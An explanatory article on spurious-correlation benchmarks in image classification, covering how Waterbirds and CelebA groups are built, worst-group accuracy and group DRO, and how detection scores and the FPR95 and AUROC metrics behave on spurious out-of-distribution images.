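# Spurious-Correlation Out-of-Distribution Splits in Waterbirds and CelebA

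## Labels, environments and two meanings of out-of-distribution

Researchers use the image datasets Waterbirds and CelebA to test whether a classifier has learned what its label names or only something that usually appears with it. In Waterbirds, a classifier learns to label photographs "waterbird" or "landbird", and most of the training photographs show waterbirds over water and landbirds over land. Given a picture of an empty lake, the classifier outputs "waterbird" with a probability close to one, even though neither label applies.

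Ming, Yin and Li (2021) tested this case in *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They trained a ResNet-18, a small standard image network, on Waterbirds and then showed it birdless water and land scenes from a collection of place photographs. On average, the network labelled 93.9% of the water scenes "waterbird" and 80.7% of the land scenes "landbird". A two-class network has to return one of its two labels, so these shares alone don't measure how high the probabilities were. They do show that the output depended on the background, because a network that had learned only about birds would not be expected to sort these scenes by background.

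The *label feature* is the part of an image that makes its label true. In Waterbirds, this is the bird, including its colouring and the shape of its beak and claws. The *environment feature* is a part that is correlated with the label in training but does not make it true, which in Waterbirds is the water or land. Papers also call the label feature invariant, core or semantic, and the environment feature spurious or a nuisance. A *group* is all the images with one combination of label and environment, so Waterbirds has four groups, including waterbirds on land. CelebA, a set of celebrity face photographs, has the same structure, with hair colour as the label and the person's gender as the environment.

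The *correlation strength*, r, is the share of a class's training images that show its usual environment:

r = P(water | waterbird) = P(land | landbird)

The background carries no information about the bird when r = 0.5, but when r = 0.9, a rule that uses only the background gets 90% of the training labels right.

Ordinary training does little to discourage such a rule. Its technical name is *empirical risk minimization* (ERM), and it means choosing the network's weights w to make the average loss over the n training images as small as possible:

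R(w) = (1/n) · Σ ℓ(w; xᵢ, yᵢ)

Here xᵢ is an image, yᵢ its label, and ℓ a penalty for a wrong or hesitant output. A model can use any feature that lowers the average penalty, and the formula does not distinguish the bird from the water behind it. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) introduced Waterbirds, which has 4,795 training images. Only 56 of them show waterbirds on land, so these make up little more than 1% of the average. A ResNet-50 trained to minimize this average fitted every training image, including those 56. Its accuracy on new images was 97.3% on average but only 60.0% on its worst group. On CelebA the figures were 94.8% and 41.1%.

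### Answering and declining

Both failures, misclassifying a waterbird on land and assigning a bird label to an empty lake, are called "out-of-distribution" (OOD), meaning that the input comes from a different distribution than the training data. But the model should respond differently in each case. The waterbird on land still has a valid label, which the model should output, so accuracy is the natural measure. This task is called *generalization*. For the empty lake, no trained label is valid, so the model should decline to answer and there is no accuracy to measure. This task is called *detection*.

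The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) separates the tasks by the kind of change involved. Covariate shift changes how the inputs look but not the set of labels, while semantic shift introduces things the label set does not cover. Detection mostly concerns semantic shift. The survey also gives a looser but perhaps more useful definition, in which detection is for inputs to which the model cannot, or should not, generalize. For example, a medical classifier might reasonably decline to classify any scan that departs from its training data, even one showing a disease it was trained to recognize.

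Researchers have never fully agreed on what "out-of-distribution" (OOD) means. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) criticized earlier work for either leaving covariate-shifted images of known classes out of the test or counting them as OOD, which penalizes a model for generalizing. *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* (Cai, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), a survey about network-structured data, explains that the meaning depends on what the detector is meant to find. A known class from a new source is in-distribution if the target is new classes, but OOD if the target is new sources.

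It helps to ask whether each Waterbirds test image contains the label feature of a trained class and whether its environment appears in the training data.

| | Environment known from training | Environment foreign to training |
|---|---|---|
| Label feature of a trained class | A waterbird on land. The model should answer "waterbird". Used by the group test, and as the in-distribution side of detection tests. | A waterbird in a living room. The model should still answer "waterbird". Used by tests of generalization to new settings, but by neither of the Waterbirds tests discussed here. |
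| No label feature of a trained class | An empty lake. The model should decline. Used by the spurious OOD test. | A cat indoors. The model should decline. Used by the conventional OOD test. |

The *group test* measures accuracy on known labels in every environment, separately for each group. It contains only kinds of birds and places seen in training, but changes how often each pairing appears. This is a fairly mild form of "out-of-distribution", yet the 2019 network's accuracy still fell to 60%.

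A detection test needs one set of images that the model should accept and another that it should reject. Ming and colleagues call an image of an empty lake a *spurious OOD image* because it has an environment feature known from training but no label feature of any trained class. A boat on a lake also qualifies. The equivalent in CelebA is a bald man, whose gender is familiar from training but who has no hair colour. Zhang and Ranganath (2023), in *Robustness to Spurious Correlations Improves Semantic Out-of-Distribution Detection*, call this kind of input "shared-nuisance" OOD. An indoor cat is a *conventional OOD image*, with neither a familiar environment nor a label feature of any trained class. Neither the lake nor the cat image contains a bird, so if a detector rejects the cat but accepts the lake, the familiar water is the likely reason, although a cat differs from a lake in more than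 its setting.

The two tasks conflict in the remaining cell, the waterbird in a living room. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a benchmark that compares detectors on common terms, want a system to accept such images, since a blurry dog is still a dog. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) examined seven detectors and found that none could reject a large share of new-class images without also rejecting many shifted images of known classes that the classifier had labelled correctly. Training can make the conflict worse. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, while also training it to make uncertain predictions on a collection of outliers. Detection of new classes improved on most of their test sets, but accuracy on shifted images of the old classes fell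 by over 10%. A good result on the group test alone is therefore not evidence that a model will reject an image of the empty lake.

### Detection as a threshold on a score

A detector computes a *detection score* S(x) for each image and compares it with a threshold λ. If S(x) ≥ λ, the system accepts the image as in-distribution and keeps the classifier's label; otherwise, it rejects the image as OOD. Most of the work in designing a detector is choosing S.

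The two most common scores are computed from the *logits*, the raw numbers, one per class, that a network converts into probabilities. Suppose the network gives the empty lake a logit of a = 3 for "waterbird" and b = −1 for "landbird".

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed the simplest score, the *maximum softmax probability*, which is the probability the network gives to its favoured class:

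max(exp(a), exp(b)) / (exp(a) + exp(b)) = 20.09 / (20.09 + 0.37) = 0.982

Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed the *energy score*, which keeps only the denominator and takes its natural logarithm:

E = −log(exp(a) + exp(b)) = −log(20.45) = −3.018

Familiar images tend to have low energy, so the detector uses −E as its score, which is 3.018 here. Again, a higher score means a more familiar image. With more than two classes, both sums run over all the logits.

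The maximum softmax probability depends only on the gap between the logits, while the negative energy also depends on their overall size. Adding 5 to both logits, making them 8 and 4, leaves the maximum softmax probability at 0.982 but raises the negative energy from 3.018 to 8.018. Liu and colleagues give a real example in which a network trained on CIFAR-10 is shown a CIFAR-10 photograph and a photograph of a house number. The softmax probabilities were 1.0 and 0.99, nearly useless for telling the two apart, while the negative energies were 11.19 and 7.11.

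Neither formula contains anything about birds, though. If water alone is enough to raise the "waterbird" logit, the lake gets a high softmax probability and a high negative energy. Li and colleagues argue that the problem is more basic than the choice of formula, because a classifier trained only on its own classes learns which class fits best, while detection requires determining whether any class fits. In their example, a network trained on cats and dogs may confidently classify an aeroplane as one of them if it shares some feature that separates the two animals.

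Li and colleagues also tried adding a third class, "anything else", to a network trained on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the new class. The network recognized bottles and cans as foreign, since they resemble cups, but did badly on hamsters and mice, which are closer to the classes it was meant to accept. The extra class works if one can predict what the foreign images will look like, which is often not possible.

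### FPR95 and AUROC

Two numbers summarize how well a score separates the images to accept from those to decline. The scores below are invented, on a scale from 0 to 100, for twenty photographs of birds and ten of empty lakes.

| Images | Detection scores |
|---|---|
| 20 bird photographs (in-distribution) | seventeen scores between 80 and 99, then 50, 45 and 30 |
| 10 empty lakes (spurious OOD) | 75, 70, 65, 60, 55, 52, 40, 35, 25, 20 |

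*FPR95*, the false positive rate at 95% true positives, is the share of OOD images that the detector wrongly accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of the in-distribution images. Lower is better. Here the detector must accept nineteen of the twenty in-distribution images, so the threshold has to drop to 45. Six of the ten lakes score 45 or more, so FPR95 is 60%.

*AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on a particular threshold. It equals the probability that a random in-distribution image scores higher than a random OOD image, with ties counting half. Twenty birds and ten lakes make 200 pairs. The seventeen high-scoring birds score higher than every lake, which accounts for 170 pairs. The birds at 50 and 45 each score higher than four lakes, and the bird at 30 scores higher than two. The total is 180 of 200 pairs, an AUROC of 90%, where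 chance is 50%. Hendrycks and Gimpel offer a rough scale, which they call debatable, that puts 90% at the bottom of "excellent", although this detector lets through six of the ten lakes at the threshold that keeps 19 of the 20 birds.

The three low-scoring birds cause this. They appear in only 30 of the 200 pairs, so they can't lower the AUROC very much. But FPR95 requires a threshold low enough to accept two of them, and most of the lakes score above that threshold. A threshold of 80 would reject every lake, but also all three birds. That option raises the AUROC whether or not anyone could use it, but has no effect on FPR95. In a real Waterbirds test, the low scorers might well be birds against the wrong background, where the bird favours one logit and the background favours the other, though this mechanism is a guess.

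Real detectors can also combine a high AUROC with a high FPR95. In the 2021 experiments of Ming and colleagues, a network trained on Waterbirds at r = 0.5 reached an AUROC of 88.5% and an FPR95 of 59.9% on spurious OOD images, close to the invented case (the FPR95 is an average over four runs with a standard deviation of 12.4 points, so its decimals mean little). The two measures can even rank detectors differently. When Liu and colleagues replaced the softmax score with the energy score on a CIFAR-10 network, the average FPR95 over six OOD test sets fell from 51.0% to 33.0%, while the average AUROC rose only from 90.9% to 91.9%. On the house-number images alone, FPR95 improved from 48.5% to 35.6%, but AUROC got slightly worse. The problem persists in newer networks. Li and colleagues ran softmax, energy and related scores on fourteen ImageNet classifiers in 2025 and found an average FPR95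 above 60%. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), which tests detectors for reinforcement learning, also reports that some detectors have a useful AUROC on particular anomalies but poor error rates at a fixed threshold.

AUROC also depends only on the order of the scores. Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a network trained on handwritten digits, and it gave the noise an average confidence of 91%. The AUROC was still 90%, because real digits generally scored even higher. Detection therefore fails when an empty lake scores as high as the bird images, not simply when the network is confident about the lake.

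Published false positive rates can be misleading to compare because papers disagree about which class is "positive", as Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023) point out in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*. Zhang and colleagues, in OpenOOD v1.5, count the OOD images as positive, so their threshold must catch 95% of the OOD images, and their false positives are the in-distribution images it rejects. On the invented scores, catching 95% of ten lakes means catching all ten, so the threshold goes just above 75 and the detector rejects three birds out of twenty. The false positive rate is then 15% instead of 60%, though both figures go by the same name. AUROC is 90% either way. Ming and colleagues set the threshold on in-distribution images, which has the practical advantage that an operator can do it before seeing any OOD images.

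## How the correlation is built into training and broken in the group test

Sagawa and colleagues created the correlation in Waterbirds by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new scenes. This let them choose how often each kind of bird appears with each kind of place, and use different proportions for training and testing. In CelebA, the correlation between hair colour and gender was already present in the photographs, so researchers can't create more examples of the rare combination.

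### Making Waterbirds

The birds come from Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 (CUB), a collection of photographs in which every bird has a species name and a segmentation mask that shows which pixels belong to it. Sagawa and colleagues first labeled seabirds (albatross, auklet, cormorant, frigatebird, fulmar, gull, jaeger, kittiwake, pelican, puffin and tern) and waterfowl (gadwall, grebe, mallard, merganser, guillemot and Pacific loon) as "waterbird". They labeled every other species as "landbird".

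They then used the mask to cut each bird out of its photograph and pasted it onto a scene from Places, a large dataset of scene photographs. The water scenes came from the ocean and natural lake categories, and the land scenes came from bamboo forest and broadleaf forest, so "land" in Waterbirds always means forest. Pasting also removes the bird's real surroundings, so the label feature and the environment feature can be chosen separately.

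The last step was to set the proportions. Sagawa and colleagues kept CUB's official division into training and test photographs and took a random 20% of the training photographs as a validation set, which researchers use to choose settings such as the learning rate. In training, they put 95% of waterbirds on water and 95% of landbirds on land, so r = 0.95. In validation and test, they split each class equally between the two backgrounds. *ExMap* (2024), a paper on finding groups when nobody has labelled them, lists the resulting counts:

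| Group | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 467 | 2,255 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 466 | 2,255 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 133 | 642 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 133 | 642 |
| All | 4,795 | 1,199 | 5,794 |

The test set splits each class evenly between land and water backgrounds, so r = 0.5 and the background does not help predict the class. The four groups are not all the same size because landbirds still outnumber waterbirds by about three and a half to one.

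### A classifier that sees only the background

Suppose a classifier ignores the bird completely. It answers "waterbird" whenever it sees water and "landbird" whenever it sees forest. On the training set, it is right about the two common groups and wrong about the two rare ones:

(3,498 + 1,057) / 4,795 = 95.0%

On the test set, the same rule gives

(2,255 + 642) / 5,794 = 50.0%

The classifier's test accuracy is 100% on landbirds on land and waterbirds on water, and 0% on landbirds on water and waterbirds on land. Only the frequency of each bird-background pairing changes between training and test, not the classifier.

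The 50% accuracy is less informative than it looks. A classifier that answers "landbird" to everything would get 77.8% on the same test images because most of them show landbirds, although it has learned even less than the classifier that gets 50%. Measuring accuracy separately for each group reveals both failures, since each classifier scores 0% on two of the four groups.

A balanced test set also makes it awkward to report an average. "Average accuracy" normally means accuracy on new images from the same distribution as the training images, and these don't qualify, because half of them show an unusual pairing, against 5% in training. Sagawa and colleagues therefore measure the accuracy A of each group separately and combine the four figures, using each group's share of the training set as its weight:

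average = 0.730 · A(landbird on land) + 0.220 · A(waterbird on water) + 0.038 · A(landbird on water) + 0.012 · A(waterbird on land)

If the test set were as skewed as the training set, reweighting would be unnecessary, but only about 64 of the 1,284 test waterbirds would be on land. An accuracy of 60% measured on 64 images has a standard error of about 6 percentage points, compared with about 2 points for 642 images. Reweighting makes it possible to keep the larger groups and still report the usual kind of average.

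The background-only classifier has a reweighted average accuracy of 95.0%. Waterbirds on land have so little weight that raising their accuracy from 60% to 100% would add less than half a percentage point to this average. Ordinary training could therefore reach 97.3% average accuracy with only 60.0% on the worst group, the results Sagawa and colleagues reported in 2019.

Papers weight the groups differently when averaging accuracy, and the choice can greatly change the result. *Distributionally Robust Post-hoc Classifiers under Prior Shifts* (Wei, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2023) reports two averages for the same ERM networks. On Waterbirds, average accuracy was 98.1% with groups weighted by their training proportions and 88.1% with groups weighted equally, while worst-group accuracy was 70.7%. On CelebA, the three figures were 95.3%, 81.2% and 44.9%. Average accuracies from different papers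 can't be compared unless both papers give their weights.

The balanced validation set also warrants some suspicion. Sagawa and colleagues balanced it to compare training methods under stable settings, but they note that in a real application the validation set would probably be as skewed as the training data. If only 5% of its waterbirds were on land, a validation set of this size would contain about 13 such images, very few for tuning a model. Most published Waterbirds results benefit from the balanced set.

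### CelebA, where nobody chose the correlation

For CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues took the existing annotations of celebrity photographs, with the tag for blond hair as the label and the tag for male as the environment feature. They also kept the official division into training, validation and test sets. They call the two classes "blond" and "dark", but the second contains every photograph without the blond tag, so "not blond" is more accurate. Jo, Kim and Chae (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, give the counts:

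| Group | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, not blond | 71,629 | 8,535 | 9,767 |
| Man, not blond | 66,874 | 8,276 | 7,535 |
| Woman, blond | 22,880 | 2,874 | 2,480 |
| Man, blond | 1,387 | 182 | 180 |
| All | 162,770 | 19,867 | 19,962 |

Blond men make up 0.9% of both the training and test sets in CelebA. The group test on CelebA therefore doesn't break the correlation the way Waterbirds does. It only reports the rare group separately, and that result depends on 180 photographs. In one comparison, Sagawa and colleagues measured a worst-group ERM accuracy of 47.8%, with a standard deviation of 3.7 points.

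The correlation in CelebA also holds for only one class. Among blond people in the training set, 94.3% are women, close to the 95% in Waterbirds. Among people who are not blond, 48.3% are men, so this class has no usual environment, and a single value of r can't describe both classes.

About 76% of the women in CelebA's training set are not blond. A classifier that sees only gender, and answers "blond" for women and "not blond" for men, would be right on 55.1% of the training images, while always answering "not blond" would be right on 85.1%. So a network can't do well on CelebA's training images by using gender instead of hair, as it can on Waterbirds by using the background instead of the bird.

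Gender is still useful when hair color is ambiguous. In the training set, the odds of being blond are about 0.32 to 1 for a woman and 0.021 to 1 for a man. If a classifier combined hair and gender by Bayes' rule, it would need evidence about 15 times as strong from a man's hair as from a woman's before it answered "blond". It is uncertain whether real networks work this way, but it would explain why they fail on blond men in particular. It would also be the right policy for reducing total errors on faces like those in the training set, and would count as a failure only if one cares about each group separately.

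### Worst-group accuracy and group DRO

*Worst-group accuracy* is the accuracy on whichever group the model handles worst:

worst-group accuracy = min over groups g of A(g)

Accuracy on any mixture of the groups is a weighted average of the group accuracies, so it can't be lower than worst-group accuracy, even on a test set made up entirely of waterbirds on land. This holds only if the images within each group stay similar. Wei and colleagues object that most realistic changes in the mixture lie between two extremes, the equal-weight average and the worst group. They also report the lowest accuracy over mixtures within a given distance of equal weights. For their ERM networks on Waterbirds, it fell from 84.3% to 76.7% as they increased the distance.

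If the aim is good worst-group accuracy, an obvious idea is to train for it. ERM minimizes the average loss over all images. *Group distributionally robust optimization* (group DRO), the method that Sagawa and colleagues tested, minimizes the largest of the groups' average losses:

R(w) = max over groups g of (1/n_g) · Σ ℓ(w; xᵢ, yᵢ), summing over the n_g training images in group g

Each group's loss is now an average over its own images, so the 56 waterbirds on land count as much as the 3,498 landbirds on land whenever they have the larger loss. Training requires labels for the background of every image as well as the bird, but the network doesn't need these labels at test time.

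Switching abruptly from one worst group to another makes training unstable, so the algorithm keeps a weight for each group and changes it gradually. At each step it

1. picks a group at random, and an image from that group;
2. multiplies the group's weight by exp(η · loss), where η is a small step size, and rescales all the weights to sum to one;
3. updates the network on that image, in proportion to the group's weight.

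For example, suppose two groups each have a weight of 0.5, the loss on the chosen image is 2, and η = 0.1. The chosen group's weight becomes 0.5 · exp(0.2) = 0.611, and rescaling then makes the two weights 0.55 and 0.45. Groups on which the network keeps doing badly therefore gain more and more weight.

On its own this achieved less than one might expect. The ERM network had already fitted every training image, and once a network does that, its loss is close to zero in every group. There is then no worst group left to improve, and ERM and group DRO are both satisfied with the same network. Sagawa and colleagues got a real difference only when they stopped the networks from fitting the training set perfectly. They did this either with a much stronger penalty on large weights (1,000 to 10,000 times the usual value) or by stopping after a single pass through the data. Their worst-group test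 accuracies from 2019 were:

| Training | Waterbirds, ERM | Waterbirds, group DRO | CelebA, ERM | CelebA, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual settings, many passes | 60.0% | 76.9% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| Strong penalty on weights | 21.3% | 84.6% | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| One pass through the data | 6.7% | 86.0% | 25.0% | 88.3% |

"Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts" describes group DRO under the usual settings as no better than ERM. This is true on CelebA, but on Waterbirds the paper's own figures show a gain of 17 points in worst-group accuracy.

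The ERM columns show that restricting the network made ERM worse on the rare group. A network that can't fit everything has to get some training images wrong, and errors on the smallest group raise the average loss least. After one pass, ERM was right on only 7.1% of the *training* images in its worst Waterbirds group, close to the background-only classifier's 0%, yet its average test accuracy was still 93.8%.

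Small groups are also a problem because a network's training loss on 56 images is a poor guide to its loss on new ones. Sagawa and colleagues compensated by adding C/√n_g to each group's loss, with C chosen on the validation set. This term is about eight times as large for waterbirds on land as for landbirds on land. The adjustment raised the strongly penalized network's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5% but lowered its average accuracy by three points. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose by about one point.

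Much of this improvement doesn't require group DRO. In a wider search over settings, group DRO reached 91.4% on Waterbirds and 88.9% on CelebA. Sampling the four groups equally often reached 88.0% and 83.3%, while ERM reached 63.7% and 47.8%. The group labels don't have to be exactly right. When Sagawa and colleagues replaced the male tag in CelebA with one for wearing lipstick and added four irrelevant tags, making 64 groups, group DRO still reached 78.9% on the worst of the original four.

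### Results from 2025 and 2026

The best worst-group accuracies have hardly changed since 2019, but newer methods have mostly reduced the labelling they need. Jo and colleagues (2025) extended group DRO to allow for changes within each group as well as changes in the mixture. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (Jo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) introduced POTER, which needs no group labels on the training images. POTER compares each training image with validation images from the rare groups, gives more weight to training images that match well, and then trains in the ordinary way. It gave waterbirds on land about ten times the normal weight and landbirds on land about a third of it.

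Luo, Zhao and Liu (2026) used no group labels in *SAGE*. They sorted the images of each class into clusters of similar images, which tended to group images by background, and trained an image generator to produce more images for the rare clusters. They then retrained the network's last layer on a balanced set of generated images.

| Method | Group labels needed | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, worst group |
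|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | None | 62.6% | 47.7% |
| Group DRO | Training and validation | 90.6% | 89.3% |
| Extended group DRO (2025) | Training and validation | 90.8% | 90.4% |
| POTER (2026) | Validation only | 90.9% | 90.4% |
| SAGE (2026) | None | 89.5% | 85.7% |

The ERM and group DRO figures are the baselines in both papers led by Jo. Some of the remaining gap to 100% on Waterbirds comes from wrong labels in the dataset.

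Differences of a point or less between methods mean little, because Group DRO alone has scored from 77% to 91% on the standard Waterbirds split, depending on the network and training. Wei and colleagues got 89.9%. *Group Distributionally Robust Knowledge Distillation* (Vilouras, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports 86.8% with a ResNet-50 and 79.6% with the smaller ResNet-18, and *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) reports 82.2%. ERM varies even more, with worst-group accuracy from 20% to 84% in *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (2026), but that study retrained only the last layer of its networks and measured accuracy on a pooled test set, so its numbers are not directly comparable with the others.

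Kim, Jo and colleagues (2026) made the test harder in *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-Source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* by removing the rarest group from each training set and then testing on it. ERM correctly classified 48.4% of waterbirds on land and 35.5% of blond men. Group DRO reached 61.4% and 63.0%, far below its usual results, because it can't give weight to a group with no training images. The Waterbirds training set still contained the 184 landbirds on water, so a background-only rule would have made mistakes there. But a network could still fit all the training data by answering "waterbird" only when it found both a waterbird and water, and that rule misclassifies every waterbird on land.

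Kim and colleagues' own method reached 87.3% and 85.0%, but it used unlabelled images of the missing group, plus a few labelled ones to choose its settings.

Without the two rare groups, r is 1 and the background-only classifier makes no training errors. Group DRO then has only two groups, which are the same as the two classes. In *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, Group DRO's worst-group accuracy fell from 82.2% to 27.6%.

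*Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) describes a method for reducing background sensitivity in the image representations of CLIP and SigLIP2, two large models pretrained to match pictures with captions. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds stayed above 90% even at r = 1. Their pretraining data presumably included many birds in unusual places, so the correlation in the Waterbirds training set was not their only source of information about birds.

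High worst-group accuracy can also fall when the images within a group change. Jo and colleagues (2025) trained on blond men without glasses and tested on blond men with glasses. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy on CelebA fell from 89.3% on the standard split to 59.8% on the new split, where their own method got 72.1%. They made a similar change to Waterbirds, where the only waterbirds on land were waterfowl in training and seabirds in the test. This did little harm to group DRO, which scored 91.7%.

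Mislabelled training images are a more general problem, because a method that gives extra weight to images with high loss also gives it to mislabelled images, not just rare ones. When Jo and colleagues (2026) flipped 30% of the training labels at random, group DRO dropped from 90.6% to 52.2% on Waterbirds, while POTER, which doesn't use the loss to choose its weights, dropped from 90.9% to 85.3%.

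### Every test image has a right answer

Every image in the group test has a valid label, so a network never has to decline to classify one, and its accuracy doesn't depend on how confident its predictions are.

A classifier could look for the features of a landbird and answer "waterbird" whenever it fails to find them. If it did this without mistakes, its accuracy would be 100% in all four groups, and the background would have no influence on its answers. But it would also answer "waterbird" for an empty lake, an empty forest or a parked car. The group test can't distinguish it from a classifier that has learned what both kinds of bird look like. Group DRO doesn't favor either classifier, since both have zero loss on every labelled image, though whether group DRO helps with detection anyway is an empirical question.

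In CelebA, a bald man belongs to the "not blond" class because he has no blond tag. A network that confidently answers "not blond" is therefore correct under the labels, even though he has no hair to classify.

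## How test images with the environment but no label feature are made

Ming and colleagues formally defined spurious OOD images, such as an empty lake or a bald man, and built three test sets from them. Most later work has reused or adapted these sets.

### The formal model

In their model, every image x comes from a class y and an environment e:

x = τ(z_inv, z_e)

Here z_inv is the label feature ("inv" stands for invariant), a vector whose distribution depends on y, and z_e is the environment feature, a vector whose distribution depends on e. The function τ turns the two vectors into pixels. Y is the set of trained classes, and E is the set of training environments. For Waterbirds, Y = {waterbird, landbird} and E = {water, land}.

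In Waterbirds, τ is close to the script that pastes a bird onto a scene. Nobody can run τ for CelebA, so researchers have to find photographs that show the right combination.

The two kinds of OOD image are then:

- spurious OOD: x = τ(z_Ȳ, z_e), where Ȳ ∉ Y and e ∈ E
- conventional OOD: x = τ(z_Ȳ, z_ē), where Ȳ ∉ Y and ē ∉ E

Ȳ is a label outside the trained classes, and ē is an environment outside the training environments.

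Neither definition depends on the correlation strength r, which describes how often y and e occur together in training. An image counts as spurious OOD if its environment occurs in training at all. An empty lake is therefore a spurious OOD image even for a network trained at r = 0.5, where water carries no information about the bird. The name is a little misleading in that case, but the definition is convenient for experiments because one can show the same lakes to networks trained at different values of r and see what the correlation changes.

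### Waterbirds and bare scenery

Ming and colleagues used three versions of Waterbirds, with r = 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. For each version, they took a ResNet-18 pretrained on other photographs and trained it for 30 epochs. The spurious OOD images were land and water scenes from Places, the dataset also used for the bird backgrounds.

The training set can stay the same size when r changes. Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues (2025) made two versions of Waterbirds for *Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, which introduced the SPROD detector. Both have 4,795 training images, like the original. About 2,400 of these show a bird on the unusual background at r = 0.5, and 480 do at r = 0.9, compared with 240 in the original at r = 0.95.

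Ming and colleagues' networks classified in-distribution images about equally well, with accuracies of 96.9%, 96.6% and 94.7% from the weakest correlation to the strongest. This check is useful because a network that had failed to learn the task would probably detect out-of-distribution images poorly for reasons unrelated to the background.

For conventional OOD images, they used three standard sets: SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers, and LSUN and iSUN, which contain photographs of scenes. They point out that scenes resemble the Waterbirds images more than numbers do. In practice, an environment can be more or less foreign, although the definition treats it as either foreign or not. A house number, like the indoor cat, also differs from an empty lake in more than its environment, so a better result on SVHN doesn't isolate the effect of the familiar water.

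### Another object or no object

The formula for a spurious OOD image includes a label Ȳ from outside the training classes, and Ming and colleagues give the example of a boat on water. But their Waterbirds test set consists mostly of scenery with no object in the bird's place. These images fit the written description, which requires only that an image contain the environment feature and no label feature, but they fit the formula only if "nothing" counts as a label.

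Zhang and Ranganath later list "no bird" as the foreign label for Waterbirds, although their example is a boat. *Image-based Outlier Synthesis With Training Data* (2026) describes the test images as showing only land and water. The "no bird" label covers both kinds of image, but a picture of a boat and a picture of an empty lake are different tests.

An image of a boat on a lake differs from the training images both in lacking a bird and in containing an unfamiliar object, whereas an image of an empty lake differs only in lacking a bird. The extra difference might make the boat easier for a detector to reject, but it could also make it harder, since a white hull at the waterline may well activate some of the features the network uses for birds. In their theoretical analysis, Ming and colleagues assume that whatever replaces the label feature favours neither class. An empty lake probably satisfies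 that assumption better than most objects would.

A detector can also score well on bare scenery without recognizing birds. Every Waterbirds training image has an object in front of a background, so a detector that responds only to whether there is an object in the foreground would get a perfect score on the usual test set. It would reject every empty lake, but it would also accept every boat. Similarly, a detector could rely on the cut-out edge that every training image has because it is a composite, since the Places scenes are untouched photographs. Pasting boats onto the lakes with the same script would remove both differences.

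The more relevant test depends on the application. A wildlife camera that takes many pictures of empty forest needs a detector that flags images without an animal. Zhang and Ranganath mention factories, where the goal is to find defective products on the usual factory floor. In that setting, the foreign thing is always an object.

### Grey hair and bald men

For CelebA, Ming and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish grey hair from other hair colours, with gender as the environment. In their training set, 82.9% of the grey-haired people are men and 82.9% of the others are women, which they round to r ≈ 0.8. The spurious OOD images are photographs of bald men, and the conventional OOD images come from the same three datasets as for Waterbirds.

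These percentages can't describe the full CelebA training set. Women make up about 58% of it, so both figures could hold only if about 38% of the celebrities had grey hair. The training images are almost certainly a subset in which the correlation is equally strong in both classes, unlike in the blond-hair task.

A photograph of a bald man still shows a face, and nearly everything in it is familiar from training except the missing hair, which would carry the label. It therefore fits neither "another object" nor "no object", and is arguably closer to the idea behind spurious OOD than a photograph of an empty lake. However, the CelebA test covers only one of its two environments, while the Waterbirds test includes both land and water. Because the CelebA test contains no bald women, it can't show whether a detector wrongly accepts an image because the person is female.

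Ming and colleagues also made a CelebA training set with r = 0.7 by leaving out some of the images. They didn't go lower, because too few images would have remained in each environment for stable training.

### Coloured digits

Their third dataset, ColorMNIST, places handwritten digits from MNIST on coloured backgrounds. The classes are the digits 0 and 1, and the environments are red, purple, green and pink. Red and purple usually appear with 0, and green and pink with 1.

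Since each digit has two usual colours, Ming and colleagues define r differently here. It is the probability of each usual colour separately:

r = P(red | 0) = P(purple | 0) = P(green | 1) = P(pink | 1)

Each of the two unusual colours has probability 0.5 − r, so the four probabilities for a digit add up to one. The share of a digit's images in either of its usual colours is 2r, which corresponds to r for Waterbirds.

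| r for ColorMNIST | Probability of each unusual colour | Share of images in a usual colour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% |
| 0.35 | 0.15 | 70% |
| 0.45 | 0.05 | 90% |

The three settings therefore match the three Waterbirds versions, but r = 0.45 looks like a weak correlation if the reader doesn't notice that the definition of r has changed.

The spurious OOD images show the digits 5 to 9 on red or green backgrounds, each a usual colour for a different class. They fit the formula exactly because they put a foreign object in a known environment. The same procedure makes the training and test images, so only the digit's shape is new. The network, trained from scratch this time, reached 99.9% accuracy on in-distribution images.

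For conventional OOD images, Ming and colleagues kept LSUN and iSUN but replaced SVHN with Textures, a set of photographs of surfaces. They probably dropped SVHN because its images of house numbers include zeros and ones, which are training classes here.

Zhang and Ranganath built a different coloured MNIST, in which the digits themselves are red or green. The digit matches the label 75% of the time, while the colour matches it 70% or 90% of the time, depending on the version. In the 90% version, colour predicts the training labels better than the digit does. Their ordinarily trained network was right on 48.9% of a balanced test set, about the same as using colour alone. This is a harder test than ColorMNIST, where the digit always determines the label.

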